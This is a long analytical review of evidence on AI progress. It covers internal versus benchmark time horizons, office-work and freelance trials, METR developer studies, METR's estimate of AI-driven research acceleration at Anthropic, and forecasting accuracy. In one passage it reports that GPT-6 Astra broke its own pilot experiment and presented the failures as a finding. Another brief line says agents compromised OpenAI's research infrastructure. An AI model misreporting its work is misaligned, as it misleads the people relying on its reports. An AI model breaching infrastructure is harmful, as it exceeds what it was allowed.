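In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google has begun to publish for Gemini 4. For the forecasts, Naam used horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows how many times longer the forecast horizons were than the companies' own, all at 80% success.

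| Forecast | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same models | 33× | 41× |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111× | 114× |
| ECI conversion, frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133× | 177× |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives the companies' internal horizons, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. He concludes that the charts mislead people about AI's current abilities and their future growth.

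OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure of 12 minutes. Curves of the kind METR uses, drawn through the midpoints of the two time bands, show 80% success at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is close to Naam's figure. They show 50% success at 51 minutes in March and about 2 hours 13 minutes in October.

Growth therefore depends on which success rate the forecaster uses. Over those seven months, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold and the 50% horizon 2.6-fold, compared with 3.8-fold on METR's current trend. Growth at 50% was only modestly slower than the trend. The 50% figure for October is also more reliable, because it falls inside one of OpenAI's bands, while the 80% figure requires extending the curve down to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

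### Three replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections that readers raised. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The formula for converting an index score into hours was fitted to models that METR has tested, and the conversion is less certain for newer ones. METR's own tests give a smaller gap. In June METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours on its usual count. If that model's curve was as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about two hours, ten times OpenAI's internal figure. Four more months of growth at METR's rate would raise that ratio to about 20. The gap therefore remains without the conversion, though the conversion may exaggerate its size.

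Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. That could explain why the ratios in the last row of Naam's table, which compares OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company, are about four times those in the first. It cannot explain the first row, which compares each company's models with themselves. Anthropic has not released comparable data. It publishes the share of its research work that Claude leads, which forecasters cannot convert into a task length. METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

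The third objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to implement an idea that cannot work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but a company's records include whatever its staff asked for. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot succeed more than 80% of the time.

The next table repeats the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, assuming that a fixed share of the tasks in both months was impossible. It gives the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks.

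| Share of tasks assumed impossible | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.9× |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 3.1× |

Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be little more than an hour, still well below the horizons that forecasters derive from tests. The effect on growth would be much greater, with the horizon growing almost as fast as METR's trend, so impossible tasks could hide most of the improvement at high success rates. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, but it cannot be more than 21% for monitoring training runs, because agents succeed at 79% of those tasks. It could be higher for other work.

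Part of the gap may also come from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, the same work would count as a shorter task at OpenAI, and the internal horizon would look shorter even if the agents performed equally well.

Naam's evidence is therefore strong on the level of ability, where a gap of around tenfold remains even after allowing for all three objections. The evidence on growth is much weaker, because it comes from a few months of data from companies whose researchers were changing how they used agents.

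### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. Epoch gave six leading models tasks from five categories of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded their output with the rubric it would apply to an employee.

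Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected every piece of that work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The rubric items a model meets may also be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to automating a job.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A reviewer has to know the subject to catch such a mistake, so checking the work can take up much of the time the model saves.

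Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six models, including the two that lead its index. Hong found that none of them met the employee standard.

The trials support the claim that AI performs worse in practice than its test scores suggest. They don't show whether it is also improving more slowly in practice than on tests, because the two larger rounds were only about a month apart and Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks will make the average score on the remaining ones rise more slowly than the models improve.

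### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The set has 240 projects in 23 fields, according to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or six projects. The same reader notes that in 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in another 35.7% the files were incomplete or unusable.

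Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 projects, in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, a score of 41% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction, so the jump of about 20 points is far too large to be noise.

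These results support the claim about level, since the best model still falls short on most of the projects while mathematics benchmarks are close to saturation. But they are evidence against slow growth in practice, because the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Extrapolating that rate would be a mistake, since the score cannot exceed 100% and the last projects may be much harder than the first.

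Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, anticipated this pattern in March 2025. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he wrote that there were no good benchmarks for remote work, and that if there were, models would score so badly that a straight-line forecast might put success decades or even centuries away. Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do at all, he prefers to ask how hard they are in principle, for example by comparing the computing power and data available for training with what a human brain uses. AI went from being unable to do the work in Mazeika and colleagues' index to doing it at some minimal level in about a year.

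### METR's trials with programmers

METR has run two trials that measure the effect of AI on human work more directly. In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between tasks with and without AI should be due to the AI.

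In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result became widely known, but it concerns tools from several model generations ago.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found signs that AI had begun to save time, but neither group's result rules out that AI had no effect. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

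METR considers these estimates unreliable because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours.

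A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, and that all ten take equally long by hand. The true saving is 21.5%, but a trial without those three tasks would measure 5%.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. It expects these biases to get worse as AI improves and fewer people agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving every participant the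 same fixed tasks.

The first trial showed that models can score well on tests without saving experts any time, which supports the claim about level. Comparing the two trials can't show whether growth is slower in practice, because the participants, pay and choice of tasks changed along with the models.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) also examines one cause of the gap. METR had agents attempt 18 real tasks from the first trial's projects, each of which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. It scored the results first with the projects' automatic tests and then by human review, and the agents did substantially worse under human review.

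### Harm and jobs

A government worried about dangerous uses should not reduce its estimate of AI's abilities by Naam's factor of 33. Low reliability across a company's everyday tasks matters to an employer, but an attacker can choose the task, try again after each failure and ignore untidy code. Attackers can often tell immediately whether an intrusion has worked, which makes hacking more like METR's checkable tasks than like Epoch's office work. According to OpenAI, agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. That year, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of more than a few hours unless someone helped.

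Trials of real work are a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than test scores are. An employer saves little by handing a task to AI if someone must check and repair every result. This helps explain why benchmark scores have risen much faster than economic effects. It also means that change can be sudden for a particular task, because the employer can hand it over once the output is reliably good enough, as Epoch AI did with its charts. A labour ministry would learn more from the share of complete tasks that employers accept in each occupation than from an average score.

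Current abilities can still mislead a ministry that looks several years ahead. Erdil criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If labour is half the cost of each task and AI cuts labour costs by 30%, each task becomes 15% cheaper, which raises productivity on those tasks by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to the published figure.

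Erdil considers this reasonable if the technology only becomes a better version of the language models of the time. The calculation's weak point is that it holds the 20% fixed for a decade, although new abilities would add tasks to it. That can happen quickly. The score on freelance work was 2.5% in October 2025 and took 13 months to pass 40%. A ministry that saw the first score as a reason to wait would have had less time than most governments need to set up a retraining programme.

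## A study inside a laboratory: is AI speeding up AI research?

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that its causes will continue as before. So far, human researchers using ever more computing power have produced most of the growth in AI capabilities. If AI systems take over part of their work, the trend may steepen, and past data will be a poor guide to how much. Forecasters call this speedup from AI systems doing AI research and development "AI R&D acceleration".

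If AI gives research a single boost, progress continues at a faster, steady pace. If that pace is twice as fast, an ability that a trendline puts two years away arrives in one. But better models may also speed up the research that produces the next models, so that the pace keeps rising. In some economic models, this feedback could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. A legislator could plan for a single boost by moving every forecast date earlier, but with feedback there would be no steady rate on which to base those dates.

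Outsiders can see little of how AI companies use AI in their research, because it happens internally and often involves unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its own use.

### What METR did and found

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included results for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

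The study was independent within limits. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though it used free computing from Anthropic. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises Anthropic's redactions.

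The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

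The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. But the result depends on the choice of method even more than the interval around the main estimate suggests, since the pace has barely changed at the bottom of the range.

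METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison is misleading.

Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at their old pace.

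### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", suggesting that it could do so soon.

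If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

Readers cannot check the 80% for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. But METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

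The public version of an earlier document, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, omitted the company's central estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic wrote there that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.

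The public evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had still more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

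### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates a factor of about ten. The argument has three steps.

It starts from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute, c, and software efficiency, s. If overall progress speeds up by a factor a while training compute keeps its old growth rate, software has to make up the whole difference:

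software speed-up = (a(c + s) − c) / s = a + (a − 1) × c/s

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Then c/s is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7, and software progress must be 2.7 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If software efficiency grows only threefold a year, software progress must be 3.5 times as fast.

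Next comes an assumption about research itself. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as roughly equally important:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, so a two- to threefold software speed-up requires a four- to ninefold labour speed-up. The table shows the results of both steps for different values of a, with c/s at 0.7.

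| Acceleration caused by AI | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 1.7× | 2.2× | 4.8× |
| 2× | 2.7× | 7.3× |
| 3× | 4.4× | 19× |

Squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and those two figures imply labour speed-ups that differ by a factor of eight, even if the formula is correct.

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring people and adding compute, which kept progress steady. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner while staff numbers grow no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain that pace.

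For instance, suppose that research inputs normally grow by 50% a year, just enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find, and that software has been advancing 2.5 times as fast as usual for six months. Researchers have used up 15 months' worth of ideas with only six months' growth in inputs. The missing nine months of growth would have multiplied inputs by 1.5^0.75, or 1.36. If labour alone has to fill the gap, that factor is squared to 1.84, and the labour speed-up rises from 6.25 to about 11.5. If inputs normally double each year, it rises to about 18. So ten is a reasonable result of Cotra's assumptions, but other reasonable assumptions would give quite different numbers.

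A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher can do everything ten times faster. That is worth far more than having ten times as many staff, who would have to coordinate and often wait for one another's results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration". In discussing an earlier Anthropic model, it describes even a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

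Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. This agreement is weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A separate survey by METR (2026) found that people reported a threefold median gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

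### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the biggest reason. They focus on when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably come in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

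Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their own model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

They then made new forecasts in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
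|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. The earliest date comes from the most fragile method, which keeps only the runs of the original model that reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Hardly any did, so the forecast depends on a few extreme runs in which AI was unusually good at research. If Anthropic sped up for some other reason, those are the wrong runs to keep. Requiring the runs to match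 a 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well gives a later date.

How much a forecaster should change their forecast depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. Someone who gives a claim a 4% chance, then reads a report that would be ten times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, should raise the chance to 29%. If the report would be 50 times as likely, the chance rises to 68%. To go higher, the forecaster must either trust the report very strongly or admit that 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

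Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Other explanations

Extra computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that companies use large amounts of compute on trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models before the final training run that produces a named model. Growth in this compute could have sped up even if growth in compute for final training runs did not.

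Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' output by K, they have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%, so the share of the acceleration that METR credits to AI falls from 80% to 44%. The estimated gain in researchers' productivity also falls, because a 2.7-fold speed-up in software would require them to be only 2.7 times as productive, rather than the 7.3 times implied by Cotra's formula.

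Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but Anthropic may have added less, because the same scarce chips also serve paying customers. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the whole gain, because it made experiment compute more useful and so led the company to buy more. Without settling that question, a forecaster can ask whether research can keep speeding up if compute stops growing. If every speed-up requires matching compute, feedback can run only as fast as chip supply and budgets allow, and those may tighten after 2027 or 2028. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

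Ideas are getting harder to find, which also limits feedback. Cotra uses this to argue that AI must already be helping a great deal, but the same trend makes the faster pace hard to sustain. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow again.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic was late to a speed-up that OpenAI had already had. OpenAI's scores on the public capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If AI research agents had added a second doubling to the first, one might expect the industry's frontier to have sped up twice, but it did not.

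The public record fits this account, since GPT-6 Astra's index score was still close to the straight line that began with OpenAI's first reasoning model. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers also suggests that part of the change is specific to Anthropic. But public scores leave out each company's newest internal models, and METR based its guess about the cause on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. In 2027, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new line if the company was catching up, but bend upward if feedback is the cause. Feedback should also eventually bring a second speed-up at OpenAI.

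*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may just have been unusually large, in which case progress would slow once compute returned to its trend. METR's inside view of training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole acceleration. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. METR suggests the opposite, that Anthropic tunes less than its competitors, and Anthropic's own tests cannot show which is right.

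Even a true doubling on the index might mean a smaller gain in practice. METR says the link between performance on well-specified tasks and broader ability is uncertain, and its other measurements show that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. The result also comes from a single company, so governments should not apply it to the whole industry without a similar study at OpenAI or Google.

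### What outsiders would need to see

To check the size of the acceleration, outside testers would need to run Anthropic's old and new internal models on the same tests. These should be tests that the company neither chose nor trained for, and they should be hard enough that the newest model still fails many of them. The results could show how much of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 comes from tuning.

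Checking the cause requires monthly figures for experiment compute and research staff going back to 2024. If experiment compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong. METR had planned a related check on how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

An experiment would give stronger evidence than surveys or counts of code. Anthropic could randomly assign research projects to teams using its latest model or one from a year earlier, then compare how much each team's ideas improved a model. Some ideas would have to be tested on large models, because tests on small ones can miss important gains. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that brought little benefit to small models when researchers introduced it in 2019 but much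 more to large ones later.

Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model. It could give such forecasts to a third party to publish once the model is released, so outsiders could see how well the company understands its own rate of progress. Delayed publication might also work for much of the redacted material, since year-old figures would be less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report now, by subpoena if necessary.

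## Surveys and forecasting tournaments, scored against events

Researchers have checked many public forecasts of AI progress against what happened. Between 2021 and 2026, most groups of forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, and recently they also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They were mostly right that AI would have little visible effect on economic output and employment so soon. It is harder to say whether a government should correct the next forecast for these errors.

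### How researchers gather forecasts

A survey typically asks a large group of people once and doesn't reward them for being right. Sarma and colleagues note that the answers depend on how the questions are framed and who chooses to reply, and that respondents can stay too close to the first number they see.

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 people competed to make accurate forecasts and to persuade one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, who have exceptional records on general questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament on world events.

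A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who changes their mind and when. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer five or six questions each month. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons.

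The experts who took part differed somewhat from those the institute invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the invited group but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results.

### How a forecast gets a score

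For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so honesty is the best strategy.

For a quantity such as a test score, LEAP usually asks for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles. A standard way to score a percentile forecast x at level τ, when the true value is y, is

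loss = τ(y − x) if y is at least x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

Suppose a forecaster gives 40% as the 75th percentile for a benchmark. A result of 60% carries a penalty of 0.75 × 20 = 15 points, while a result of 20% carries a penalty of 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. Because a result above the forecast carries three times the penalty of one equally far below it, the forecaster does best by choosing a number that the result has only a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

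Scores of this kind penalise overconfidence, which is common. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on AI's performance in 2027. On a question about programming contests, their intervals were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

Some questions have no measurable answer. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording, according to the discussion below its *Introducing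 LEAP*. News reports that quote a 23% chance therefore misstate what the experts predicted.

### The record before 2025

In the earliest large survey, conducted in 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for fully human-level AI moved from 2061 in that survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The change might be a response to real progress, or it might continue an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

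Forecasts of benchmark scores did worse. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest to predict scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 57% on MMLU, but the best models reached 50% and 68%.

The XPT repeated the pattern over a longer period. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

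| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score.

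Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours simple rules.

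### One-year forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest shows that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Around the start of 2025, its 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

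| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
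| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, but overestimated a third and public concern. They underestimated revenue and hacking the most.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents mentioned growth rates of threefold at most, which would have raised $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

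Some respondents expected low reported scores on Cybench because companies might not want to publish evidence that their models could hack. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. This alone proves little, since events with a 30% chance happen almost a third of the time. Still, a safety agency should notice that a group unusually worried about AI risk, and accurate on mathematics, underestimated two of the dangers it monitors.

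### The panel's forecasts and the results in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He included his own forecasts, having joined LEAP in August 2025. The table combines his figures with the panel's.

| Question | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
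| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Public 50%, experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of US work done with AI, end of 2025 | Typical forecast 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

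In the most striking case, FrontierMath, the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before the deadline for the 32% forecast. The panel's published question asks about the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so Todd may have misstated the deadline, but a score of 94% is far above the forecast either way. Only 23% of experts had expected models to reach 90% by the end of 2030.

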